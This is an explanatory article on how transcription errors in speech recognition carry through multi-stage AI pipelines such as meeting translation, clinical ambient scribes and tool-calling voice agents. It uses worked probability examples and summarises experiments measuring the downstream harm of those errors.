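# How Errors Compound in Multi-Stage Speech and Text AI Systems

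## How speech pipelines are built and how their errors are counted

A multi-stage speech system is a chain of AI models that takes speech as input. The first model performs automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns live or recorded speech into text. Later models translate the text, summarize it in a note, answer a question or carry out an instruction, and in some systems a final model reads the result aloud. These systems interpret in business meetings, draft doctors' notes and answer phones. Because each model works from the previous one's output, a mistake in the transcript can carry through to every later output.

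*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes a spoken quiz question about a mountie, a member of Canada's mounted police, at a subway. The recogniser wrote "Amante" for "mountie", which removed the only clue to Canada, and the language model that received the text answered New York City instead of Toronto. A second system, which processed the audio directly without a written transcript, made the same error and gave the same wrong answer.

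Cases like this one raise the question of whether errors that are harmless at one stage become harmful later in the chain. They also raise the question of whether models that work directly from audio fail differently or make much the same mistakes, hidden inside the model.

### Chains that pass text along

A cascade, or pipeline, is a series of separate models, each taking the previous one's output as its input. A downstream stage is any model or person that receives the output of an earlier stage.

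Automatic captions are the shortest chain, with one model and a human reader. A microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, and the device measures that signal thousands of times a second. The recogniser then looks for the words that best fit those measurements. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains that several written sequences may fit the same stretch of audio, especially when people talk fast, interrupt each other or use specialist terms. The recogniser normally passes only one of them to the next stage. YouTube captions videos with speech recognition, and Google's *Use automatic captioning* urges video makers to review the result.

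Spoken translation adds two models to speech recognition. Microsoft's July 2025 documentation for the Interpreter feature in Teams meetings lists three steps: speech recognition produces English text, machine translation converts it into the chosen languages, and a synthetic voice speaks the result. On that description, a French speaker's words pass through English before reaching a German listener, which adds a conversion where the meaning can shift. The May 2026 version of the page still puts speech recognition first. DeepL, a German translation company, uses the same three steps in the voice product it launched in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepL launches real-time voice-to-voice translation in 40+ languages*. DeepL bases its case for the product on its text translation, which can only work from the words the recogniser produces.

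In a third kind of chain, the transcript goes to a large language model. Hospitals use this chain in ambient scribes, products that record a consultation and draft the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes the latest generation as speech technology combined with large language models. Kuhn describes the steps that follow speech recognition. Software groups stretches of speech by voice and labels each voice as clinician, patient or someone else. The language model then writes the note piece by piece, predicting likely text from the transcript and from instructions about the note's format. The clinician reviews the draft and signs it. Each model after the microphone receives only the previous stage's output, not the consultation itself.

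Voice assistants can work the same way, with a synthetic voice at the end. LiveKit, which sells voice-agent tools, calls this pipeline "the current industry standard" in *Pipeline vs. Realtime*. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends it where each stage must be visible or replaceable. A developer can store the transcript, check it against company policy before the language model responds, and hold back the synthetic voice until the system has an approved answer.

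### Models that skip the transcript

An end-to-end, or direct, model converts audio to the final output without passing a transcript between stages. Google has moved its meeting translation to this design. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) reports that Google's older pipeline ran four to five seconds behind the speaker and accumulated errors at each stage. The direct model runs about two seconds behind. It predicts short codes for the translated speech, typically sixteen for each tenth of a second, along with a text token that helps guide the audio.

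Google's speech-to-speech model still relied on a cascade for its training data. Engineers transcribed recordings with ASR, machine-translated the transcripts and synthesised the translated speech. They filtered out clips that failed automatic checks, but the model learned from any mistakes that got past the filters. The first version covered only translation between English and five other languages, so Google's Pixel 10 phone also uses a cascade to support more languages. In June 2026, Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* announced a newer speech-to-speech model for more than 70 languages, which the company began adding to the Google Translate app.

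A speech language model, or speech LLM, is a large language model that accepts audio directly as well as text. *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction. An audio encoder, often taken from a speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper, turns sound into numerical representations. An adapter then converts these into a form the language model can process alongside text. This design can give the language model tone of voice, emphasis and hesitation, which a transcript mostly discards. Cascades have an advantage in training because engineers can train each part on its own large dataset, while direct translation models need recordings paired with translations, which are scarce.

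*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes three successive designs of OpenAI's consumer voice product. The first was a cascade, and the second was a speech-to-speech model that still took turns with the user. The current system, GPT-Live, has a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder work to a separate model. This reintroduces a hand-over, though a different one from the cascade's, and OpenAI tells developers to check whether it preserves the caller's intent.

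Transcripts are also still used. Uberti and Malkani report that the screen display and parts of the company's analytics and safety infrastructure still work on separate messages, so a server assembles these from partial transcripts and timing signals during the conversation. A wrong word in a transcript does not necessarily affect the spoken reply, but it could affect a safety check.

Both designs are in wide use as of late 2026, sometimes in the same product. DeepL and Microsoft document cascades for translation, and ambient scribes generally use them too. Google and OpenAI have put direct audio models at the front of their main voice products.

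### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser is word error rate (WER). A tester takes a reference transcript, normally a careful human one, and software lines it up with the recogniser's text so that as few edits as possible turn one into the other. Then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words actually spoken. A lower figure is better. The figure can exceed 100%, since a recogniser can insert more words than anyone spoke. Companies advertise with it: DeepL's *Real-time voice-to-voice translation* reports a "market-leading" WER on the company's own private test set.

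Suppose a doctor dictates a 200-word note that contains the phrase "no allergy to penicillin". The recogniser drops "no", so the note records an allergy that the patient does not have. This one error gives a WER of 25% for the four-word phrase but only 0.5% for the whole note. If the recogniser's only errors were ten dropped "um"s, the WER would be 5%, ten times as high, but the note's medical meaning would be unchanged.

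Many testers strip fillers from both texts before they count, so "um" doesn't affect the score. But the formula still gives "no" the same weight as "the". WER doesn't reflect the direction of a mistake either. If a recogniser inserts a "no" and so hides a real allergy, that also counts as one error, even though it could kill someone.

Noise is the other quantity that most tests report, because testers often provoke errors by mixing noise into clean speech. They state its level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is how loud the speech is relative to the noise, in decibels:

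SNR = 10 · log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise. At 5 dB it has about three times the power, and at 0 dB the two have equal power. Billa, for instance, mixed the sound of several people talking into recordings at ratios of 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB.

### Kinds of error

A substitution does the most damage when the wrong word makes sense in context. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives two examples from dental dictation. In one, a recogniser produced "the upper left K9 is measly angulated", where the dentist must have said "canine" and "mesially" (towards the midline of the jaw). In the other, "upper right canine" became "upper left canine". Any dentist would notice the two wrong words in the first transcript. The single wrong word in the second is easier to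 miss because the phrase still reads normally, but it names the wrong tooth.

Omissions are harder to spot because nothing in the transcript shows that something is missing. Some happen before recognition starts. Kuhn points out that the system never receives a finding the doctor sees but does not say aloud, or a patient's gesture towards the place that hurts. A transcript that lacks this information could still have a WER of zero.

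An ASR hallucination is fluent text in a transcript that matches nothing in the audio. WER counts each invented word as an insertion, so a made-up ten-word sentence in a thousand-word conversation adds one percentage point, the same as ten stray syllables each transcribed as a word. Measuring how often this happens requires auditing real transcripts.

Language models later in the pipeline also fabricate content. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, lists notes that document examinations nobody carried out, and Kuhn describes notes that record a symptom the patient denied as one the patient has. Finding which model caused an error requires comparing the note with the transcript and the transcript with the recording, which is possible only if the system has kept both.

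Other errors leave every word correct but attribute something to the wrong person. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) counts wrong-speaker errors separately from deletions, substitutions and additions. Ordinary WER misses them because it ignores who said what. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used a commercial scribe at a Californian health system. Some had seen drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's.

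The same clinicians said the system sometimes treated background speech as relevant. In one case, a nurse came into the room about another patient, and the discussion of that patient's chemotherapy order appeared in the draft. The system could not tell which speech belonged to the consultation, so a more accurate recogniser would not have helped and might have made things worse by capturing the order more exactly. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes a setting, still in preview, meant to make a voice model respond only to speech directed at the device.

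### What becomes of an error

An absorbed error doesn't change the meaning of the final output. The ten dropped "um"s are the clearest example, since a note-writing model would have left them out anyway. Repeated or missing small words are often absorbed too. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, testers marked down several products' transcripts for such errors but judged the overall content unaffected.

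Other errors pass through unchanged. If the transcript wrongly has "upper left canine" and the note repeats it, the later model has neither corrected the error nor made it worse.

An amplified error has worse consequences in the final output than at the stage where it arose. In a conversational version of the penicillin case, a patient tells her doctor that she has no allergy to penicillin and that she took it last winter without trouble. The recogniser drops the "no". Anyone who reads the whole transcript can see that the two remarks conflict. But a language model that summarises the conversation may write "Allergies: penicillin" and leave out that she took the drug safely, so nothing in the note points to a mistake. The error is still one word long, but it is now in a medical record that other doctors and their software will rely on.

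Polished text similarly makes readers less wary than clumsy text does. The orthodontic study warns that clinicians may trust a transcript too much once a correction step has given it near-perfect grammar and formatting.

Whether an error is harmless therefore depends on who or what reads the output. A deaf viewer cannot use the sound to correct a wrong caption, as a hearing viewer usually can. *Captions*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, says automatically generated captions are not sufficient on their own. People who watch a dubbed video because they do not know the original language are in much the same position as deaf viewers. YouTube (2026) reports that in December 2025 more than six million viewers a day watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video. Google's *Use automatic dubbing* warns that accents, dialects and background noise in the original can cause errors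 in the dub, and the video's maker can withdraw a faulty dub but cannot edit it.

The doctor who was in the room may notice a false allergy when signing the note, but a colleague who opens the record a year later has no memory of the visit to check it against. The effect of an error also depends on which software processes the text. A language model may well correct "K9" to "canine" in a dental note, while a plain keyword search for "canine" would miss the entry. When the last stage takes an action instead of producing text, a fluent reply is little evidence that the action was correct. For a booking assistant, OpenAI advises developers to listen to the spoken confirmation and then check that the system saved the correct appointment.

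## What probability and information theory say about chained errors

### Multiplying success rates

A common way to estimate the reliability of a chain is to multiply the success rates of its stages. If speech recognition, translation and summarisation each get 95% of calls right, the chain gets about 86% right (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A chain of ten such stages would get about 60% right.

This product rule holds only if the stages fail independently and no stage repairs an earlier mistake, and speech systems meet neither condition.

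If three stages each fail on 5% of calls, the share of calls that go wrong can range from 5%, when they all fail on the same calls, to 15%, when no two fail on the same call. Independent failures give 14%, close to the worst case. Shared causes of failure make the stages fail on the same calls more often, which lowers the overall failure rate but concentrates the failures on certain callers. Suppose one caller in ten has an accent that all three models handle badly, and each model gets 59% of those calls right and 99% of the others, for an average of 95%. If failures are otherwise independent, the chain gets 89% of all calls right, compared with the 86% that the product rule predicts. But it gets only 21% right for callers with that accent, against 97% for everyone else. Background noise can have the same effect on people who call from busy places.

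A text-only experiment shows how the product rule fails when failures share a cause. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four language models that turned company filings into a financial report. The first model extracted figures, the second computed changes and ratios, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the first model's output and put an automatic number check at each of the three hand-overs. The checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Multiplying their miss rates predicts that 10.6% of the errors would survive, but 16.2% were still in the final reports. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding, unit conversion and changes of format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". A reformatted number can get past several checks for the same reason. Together the checks caught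 76.9% of the errors, barely more than the first check alone, while independent checks with the same catch rates would have caught 89%.

In the same experiment, only 60.7% of the planted numbers survived to the final report, even without any checks to remove errors. Most of the losses came at the writing stage, probably because the writer left figures out. Some of the missing errors may still do harm, since a percentage calculated from a wrong figure may stay in the text after the figure itself is gone.

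The product rule has no place for such losses, or for repairs. The 95% for a translation model normally comes from a test on correct transcripts, but the chain's success also depends on r, the share of faulty transcripts that the model still translates correctly. For recognition followed by translation,

share right = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × r

The product rule sets r to zero, which gives 90%. If the translator copes with 60% of faulty transcripts, the figure is 93%.

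Later stages can also magnify what they receive. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) derives a limit for chains whose outputs are numerical. Let ε_k be the largest error that stage k adds by itself, and L_k the largest factor by which its task can magnify a discrepancy in the input. The error after stage k is then at most

e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k · e_(k−1)

If three stages each add an error of at most 1 and halve whatever error they receive, the final error is at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. If they double it, the limit is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the 4 comes from the first stage. This explains why early errors can matter most, but the formula is hard to apply to language. A dropped "um" and a dropped "no" affect a doctor's note very differently. A single factor for the note-writing stage would have to cover the worst possible word, which would make the limit too loose to use.

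### From errors to harmful outputs

A more practical calculation counts what becomes of the errors. If each faulty transcript contains one error, the share of outputs that are harmful is

H = e × (1 − a) × h + d

where e is the share of transcripts with an error, a the share of those errors that later stages absorb, and h the share of surviving errors that do harm. The last term, d, is the share of outputs that are harmful only because of a later stage's own mistake.

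Suppose 10% of transcripts contain an error, later stages absorb 90% of the errors, and 5% of the rest cause harm. Leaving d aside, the rate of harmful outputs is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000. A new recogniser halves the error rate to 5%, but its errors are plausible wrong words instead of obvious nonsense. Later stages now absorb only 60% of them, and 10% of the rest cause harm. The rate of harmful outputs becomes 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 20 in 10,000, which is four times as high as before.

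If the note-writing model causes another 30 harmful outputs in 10,000 by itself, the totals are 35 and 50. With the old recogniser, a perfect transcript would then prevent only a seventh of the harmful outputs, because the note-writing model causes the rest.

Averages for a and h can mislead because both values vary widely between kinds of error. Suppose that of 1,000 faulty transcripts, 900 have only a misheard filler and 100 have a wrong drug name. Later stages absorb all the filler errors and half of the drug errors, or 95% of the total. If a fifth of the 50 surviving drug errors do harm, there are ten harmful outputs, all from the drug errors that made up only a tenth of the original total. Calculating the harmful outputs for each kind of error separately and adding the results avoids this problem.

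The share of errors that do harm also depends on whether anyone notices them in time. Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to look for suspicious figures in each stage's output without seeing the original filings. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first output but only 50.9% in the last. Their example starts with a cost of $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The second model calculates an 8.3% rise from it, the third writes of "significant cost headwinds", and the reviewer approves the reasoning. A reader would then have to reverse the calculation to find the error.

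Even a low error rate can make a large share of the records of a rare fact false. Suppose 90% of patients say they have no allergy to penicillin, 10% say they have one, and the recogniser drops the word "no" 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have a correctly recorded allergy and 18 have a false one, so about 15% of the recorded allergies are false.

### The cost of keeping one transcript

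Part of a cascade's loss comes from the hand-over itself, where the recogniser normally passes on only its likeliest transcript.

Ney (1999), in *Speech translation*, analysed this using the Bayes decision rule, under which the system should choose the translation that is most probable given the audio. Ney judged that none of the existing approaches modelled the interaction between recognition and translation directly, and suggested two new methods. Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, later set out the steps that lead from this ideal to an ordinary cascade. Let X be the audio, S a possible transcript and T a possible translation. The ideal choice is

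T̂ = argmax_T P(T | X)

where argmax_T means "the T that gives the highest value". Since the speaker might have said any of the possible transcripts, the probability of a translation is a sum over all of them, each weighted by its own probability:

P(T | X) = Σ_S P(T | S, X) · P(S | X)

A cascade simplifies this twice. Its translator doesn't receive the audio, so P(T | S) replaces P(T | S, X). It then keeps one term of the sum, in two steps:

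Ŝ = argmax_S P(S | X), then T̂ = argmax_T P(T | Ŝ)

Engineers accept the second simplification because the full sum has too many terms to compute. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word transcripts.

Here is a case where it does damage. A patient speaks to a doctor through a translation system, and the recogniser finds three candidates:

| Possible transcript | Probability | Meaning for the doctor |
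|---|---|---|
| I can take aspirin | 0.40 | Aspirin is allowed |
| I can't take aspirin | 0.35 | Avoid aspirin |
| I cannot take aspirin | 0.25 | Avoid aspirin |

This example assumes that the translator renders each sentence correctly and translates "can't" and "cannot" the same way. The ideal system adds 0.35 and 0.25 to get a 0.60 probability that the speaker can't take aspirin, so it tells the doctor to avoid it. The cascade passes on "I can take aspirin" because that is the most likely single transcript. If the probabilities are accurate, the cascade is wrong in 60% of such cases and the ideal system in 40%.

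The loss arises because the safe meaning is split between two wordings. It can't arise in this form if one transcript has a probability above 0.5, since the others combined can't outweigh it. Sperber and Paulik therefore expect systems that avoid choosing a single transcript early to do better mainly on difficult audio, where the recogniser's top transcript has a lower probability.

This reasoning ignores that some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that wrongly allowing aspirin is 100 times as harmful as wrongly withholding it. A system that minimises expected harm should then translate "can take" only if its probability exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. At 90%, the cascade's transcript is probably right, but the system should still ask the patient to repeat the sentence. A translator that receives only the words "I can take aspirin" cannot distinguish 90% from 99.9%.

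Sperber and Paulik name two further weaknesses of cascades that can occur even when every word in the transcript is correct. One is a mismatch of styles, where the recogniser produces unpunctuated speech but the translator was trained on edited prose. The other is the loss of whatever the transcript leaves out. They give the example of "this is my niece, Lucy", which can introduce Lucy to someone or tell Lucy who the niece is. Intonation distinguishes the two meanings, which have considerably different Japanese translations.

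### Passing on more than the best guess

Researchers have long tried to keep more of the recogniser's uncertainty, for example by passing on an n-best list of the n most likely transcripts instead of just one. In the aspirin case, a list of two would still fail, because "can take" leads by 0.40 to 0.35 until the third transcript is counted. The result also depends on how the system uses the list. *Does Joint Training Really Help Cascaded Speech Translation?* (Tran, Thulke and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that translates each candidate, multiplies the transcript's probability by the translation's score and picks the highest product. If the translation scores are equal, this search chooses "can take" even with all three transcripts, because it compares candidates individually and doesn't add the probabilities of those that agree.

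Adding probabilities works only if the system can identify translations that mean the same thing. The ideal formula above counts translations separately when their wording differs, so a meaning can lose because its probability is split among several translations, as well as among several transcripts.

Still, a lower-ranked candidate is often better than the top choice. Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *When End-to-End is Overkill* that the top-ranked of five transcripts led to the best-scoring translation only 45% of the time.

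N-best lists waste space because most candidates differ by only a word or two. A lattice stores the alternatives as a network of paths and keeps only one copy of the stretches they share. If a sentence has ten uncertain places with two options each, a lattice needs 20 entries for those places but represents 1,024 transcripts. A confusion network is a simpler version that lines up the competing words position by position. Sperber and Paulik describe follow-up work that proposed both as more effective and efficient than n-best lists, though the translator must accept a network as input.

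Finkel and colleagues (2006) instead treated a whole chain of text-analysis programs, such as those that find names or grammatical structure, as a network of linked probabilities and used random sampling to find the most likely final output. In the aspirin case, this would mean drawing 100 transcripts at random according to their probabilities and translating each one. About 60 of the translations would tell the doctor to avoid aspirin, so picking the most common instruction would give the right answer without the need to list every possibility.

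A confidence score gives less information than any of these methods. It may flag "can" as doubtful for the next stage without showing that the alternative was "can't". But it is easy to add to an existing system and is enough to trigger a request to repeat the sentence.

The recogniser can also pass on its internal states, the numerical representations it forms before it outputs words. According to Sperber and Paulik, these states weaken the effect of an early wrong choice, can carry information missing from the words, and let engineers train both stages together. However, joint training needs recordings paired with translations.

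All these remedies depend on the recogniser's probabilities being accurate. If it wrongly gives "can take" a probability of 0.95, a sum over transcripts will repeat the mistake. One solution is to give the later stage the original audio along with the transcript, a design Sperber and Paulik call a triangle model. They argue that a properly trained triangle model should never do worse than the cascade it extends, because it can always ignore the audio.

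Something similar happens in chains of text models. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that they lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy at their hand-overs. In its tests, some stages pass on only a problem's quantities and question, while others also pass on the stated relationships between the quantities. The paper's remedy, "re-grounding", adds the original problem before a later stage's input without changing the stage's instructions.

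Another approach keeps the single transcript but trains the translator on text with artificial recognition mistakes, so that it tolerates real ones better. In the formula for harmful outputs, this raises a, the share of errors absorbed. The translator still can't correct a wrong word if nothing in the transcript suggests that it's wrong.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory gives a general argument for keeping the audio. The mutual information between two things, written I(X; Y), is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Let Y be the correct answer to some task, X the audio and S the transcript. If the recogniser makes S from X alone, the data processing inequality states that

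I(S; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A transcript cannot hold more information about the correct answer than the audio it came from. If the sentence "you took the tablets" is equally often a question and a statement, and intonation always shows which, the audio holds one bit about the speaker's intention and a transcript without punctuation holds none. Billa calls the difference between the audio's information about the correct answer and the transcript's the acoustic surplus. For tasks where this surplus is close to zero, Billa's "cascade equivalence hypothesis" predicts that a direct model and a cascade with the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

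The inequality limits only how much information is present, and a model may use that information badly. It therefore doesn't prove that direct models must be better, though it is sometimes taken as proof. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) study classifiers that sort examples into two groups. They prove that processing the data first can never help an ideal classifier, which knows the true probabilities. They also study a classifier that estimates the centre of each group from training examples and assigns new cases to the nearest centre. For any finite number of training examples, some form of processing reduces this classifier's errors.

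The effect can be large. With ten training examples per group, 1,000 measurements per example, and the two groups' centres each two standard deviations from their midpoint, their formula gives an error rate of about 30%. Reducing the data to 100 measurements per example, without moving the centres closer together, lowers the error rate to about 10%. The classifier improves because the smaller set has less random variation, even though it contains no new information. With 10,000 examples per group, both error rates are within 0.1 percentage points of the ideal 2.3%. A transcript may help in a similar way, since it removes much of the variation between voices, rooms and microphones. That would favour cascades most where recordings for training a direct model are scarce.

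*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ideal observer with one that can use only a given family of models. It measures information by how much the input improves the best prediction available from that family. In the paper's example, an encrypted message holds as much information in the classical sense as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a language model can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted. In much the same way, speech recognition makes the contents of a recording usable to a language model that can read only text.

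Xu and colleagues describe this as violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is largely about terminology, since the inequality holds for classical information but doesn't apply to usable information. Either way, access to the audio doesn't guarantee that a direct model will use it. Billa found that the speech LLMs examined retained pitch and loudness but made little use of them.

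The inequality also allows a later stage to correct errors, because that stage may have information that the recording doesn't contain. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, the recogniser wrote "immutable distributed lecture" where the speaker said "ledger", and a translator that has learned the usual phrase could correct it. A medical system could similarly check a drug name against the patient's prescriptions. With such outside knowledge, a cascade can have more information than the audio alone provides. A direct model with the same knowledge would still have at least as much information available as the cascade, though it might not use it well.

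This kind of repair favours what is common over what is rare. Suppose that, judging by sound alone, a dictated dose is nine times as likely to be "fifty" as "fifteen", but doctors order 15 milligrams of this drug 99 times as often as 50. Combining the two gives odds of 11 to 1 for "fifteen", so a model that changes "fifty" to "fifteen" will be right eleven times out of twelve. In the remaining case, it replaces a correct dose with a wrong one.

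## Experiments that feed flawed transcripts to the next stage

Only experiments can show what share of transcript errors does not make a later stage's output worse. In the basic design, experimenters run the later model on a perfect transcript, known as the oracle condition, and then on transcripts with errors, keeping the model and its instructions the same. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly from perfect transcripts and 75% from a recogniser's, recognition errors reduce its accuracy by five percentage points. A better recogniser would not fix the 20% of questions that the model gets wrong even with perfect transcripts.

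Experimenters can get flawed transcripts by running a real recogniser on recordings with added noise, or by changing words in a correct transcript. Adding noise produces realistic mistakes, but often several at once, so it is hard to tell which one harmed the next stage's output. Editing the transcript lets experimenters test a single mistake, though it may not be one that a recogniser would make.

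### Answering questions in Korean

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, used background noise to produce flawed transcripts of 1,500 questions from a Korean reading test. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. A synthetic voice read the questions aloud, and Jung and Choi added noise at seven levels, from an SNR of +20 dB down to −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Whisper transcribed the questions, and four language models answered them using its transcripts and the correct text of the passages.

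Because spacing between Korean words varies, Jung and Choi measured the recogniser by its character error rate, which works like WER but counts characters. They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer.

| Question the model received | Character error rate | F1, weakest model | F1, strongest model | Share of oracle F1 kept, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
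| Perfect text (oracle) | 0% | 0.663 | 0.870 | 100% |
| Transcript at +20 dB | 3.5% | 0.654 | 0.865 | 99% |
| Transcript at +5 dB | 6.9% | 0.636 | 0.839 | 96–97% |
| Transcript at 0 dB | 11.4% | 0.623 | 0.808 | 93–94% |
| Transcript at −5 dB | 25.8% | 0.556 | 0.718 | 81–84% |
| Transcript at −10 dB | 49.8% | 0.469 | 0.586 | 63–71% |

Jung and Choi report that the models kept about 99% of their scores at +20 dB, 96% at +5 dB and 67% at −10 dB. Stronger models lost about the same proportion as weaker ones. At −10 dB the strongest model scored lower than the weakest did with perfect questions. Jung and Choi conclude that the main problem is information lost in the transcript, which a better language model can do little to restore. A speech LLM built on nearly the same language model as one of the four did better at every noise level, so some of that information was still in the audio. All four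 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may recover more from the text.

The test conditions favored the cascade. Each model could use the passage to work out what a garbled question meant, and all the speech came from a single, clear synthetic voice. Jung and Choi also left out every question that contained digits, to avoid ambiguity in how the voice would read them, which removed a kind of error that later stages handle badly.

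For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models, the share of answers that matched exactly fell from 72.9% with perfect text to 70.5% at +5 dB, a net loss of 36 questions out of 1,500. The paper's sample prompt shows how this can happen. In English translation, the question is "What was the calendar of the Qing dynasty?", but the transcript has "first dynasty" instead. The new question is grammatical and sensible, and only the passage, which is about the Qing calendar, suggests an error.

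Jung and Choi argue that Korean is especially sensitive to small transcription errors. A written Korean character stands for a whole syllable, and in words of Chinese origin one syllable often carries its own meaning. They collected 1,206 cases in which the transcript differed from the question by exactly one character. Qwen2.5-7B answered 53.4% of these exactly right, compared with 72.9% of all questions when the text had no errors.

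The paper gives no perfect-text score for the same 1,206 cases, so the 19.5-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of one wrong character. Questions with rare names, for example, may be both easier to mishear and harder to answer. The model did better (59.0%) on the full set of questions at −5 dB, where a quarter of all characters were wrong, although that set includes questions that Whisper transcribed perfectly. The paper also reports a lower score for errors in content words (53.2%) than in grammatical particles (55.3%), but with only 150 particle cases, a two-point difference could easily be chance. One-character errors clearly can change a question's meaning, but how often they cause a wrong answer remains unknown.

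Jung and Choi also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that warned the model of possible recognition errors and asked it to infer the original intent. Averaged over the seven noise levels, the warning changed the F1 scores of the two largest models by less than 0.01. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.008 and that of SOLAR-10.7B, the weakest model, by 0.037. They tested only one wording, so a different prompt might do better. But a general warning doesn't identify which words are wrong, and it may lead a model to treat correct words as errors.

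### Voice agents that act on a request

In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) ran the same request with and without a single changed word, a comparison that is missing for the one-character errors. They studied voice agents that call tools, in which the language model turns a spoken request into a command for other software. For example, "Set the temperature to 22" becomes a call to a thermostat function with the value 22.

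Wang and colleagues first tested how ordinary recognition errors affect an agent, using 594 English requests in synthetic speech. With perfect transcripts, the agent made the right decision in 82.3% of cases, which includes making no call when none was needed. Transcripts from three recognisers lowered this to between 71.9% and 74.9%, a relative loss of 9% to 13%, although their WERs were only 6.3% to 8.1%. A command has to be exactly right, and the agent had no passage to check the request against.

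They then took 210 requests and made seven versions of each, with one edit per version, so that harmful and harmless edits would have the same WER. In the thermostat example, one version changes "the" to "a" and another changes 22 to 32. The last column of the table comes from transcripts with ordinary recognition errors, which may contain several mistakes, and the agent may have failed for other reasons.

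| Word affected | Edits that turned a right call wrong | Edits that turned a wrong call right | Net loss (percentage points) | Failures after real recognition errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 20 of 42 |
| Number, date or time | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 35 of 104 |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 37 of 128 |
| Word that signals the intended action | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 23 of 87 |
| Other detail the command needs | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 29 of 159 |
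| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 19 of 201 |
| Any other word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 17 of 236 |

The most frequent recognition errors were the least harmful. A second language model gave the same ranking, with losses from 1.0 to 23.3 points.

Only 51 of the 210 calls went from right to wrong, which is puzzling because a wrong number that goes straight into a command should nearly always make the command wrong. If the agent originally got about 82% of these requests right, as it did overall, about 120 calls stayed right despite a changed number. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the agent could easily recover the original number after some edits, like "two" to "to", in which case the figures understate the harm from a plausible wrong number.

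Most of the failures would also have been hard to catch automatically. Of the 216 calls that an edit spoiled, 103 had a wrong value, 42 used the wrong tool and 17 involved a wrong decision about whether to make a call. Software that checks only whether a call is complete and correctly formatted would miss these 162 failures, three quarters of the total.

In longer conversations, an agent can ask the user to repeat something, but more errors can also occur. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents on whole tasks and found that accented speech lowered the completion rate of cascades by 10 percentage points on average and 17 in the worst case. Background noise also lowered it by 10 points, and accent and noise together lowered it by 19. The design is less controlled than that of Wang and colleagues because noise can disrupt turn-taking as well as the transcript.

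### Summaries and clinical notes

A summary leaves out most of what people say, so it should tolerate more errors than a command. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, tested this on meeting transcripts read aloud by a synthetic voice, with echo and office noise at increasing levels. Four language models summarised the resulting transcripts, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also judged which summaries were better. The drop in quality became statistically significant only when the WER reached about 20%, though this threshold ranged from 7% to 30% across models.

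Errors below that threshold may still be harmful. With only 35 meetings, the test could miss a moderate loss, and an overall preference for one summary is a poor measure of the harm from a single wrong name. Noise can also have little effect because the later stage was already failing. When Shapira and colleagues had the same models label remarks by type, such as question or statement, noise made little difference, but the models did poorly even with perfect transcripts.

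Shapira and colleagues also corrected one type of word at a time. Correcting names produced the largest improvement for the amount of text corrected, both in question answering with all four models and in GPT-4o-mini's summaries. Correcting verbs or adverbs helped GPT-4o-mini's summaries very little. Correcting all the content words in the worst transcripts lowered the WER from about 90% to 40%, and the summaries were much better than those from ordinary transcripts with a WER of 40%.

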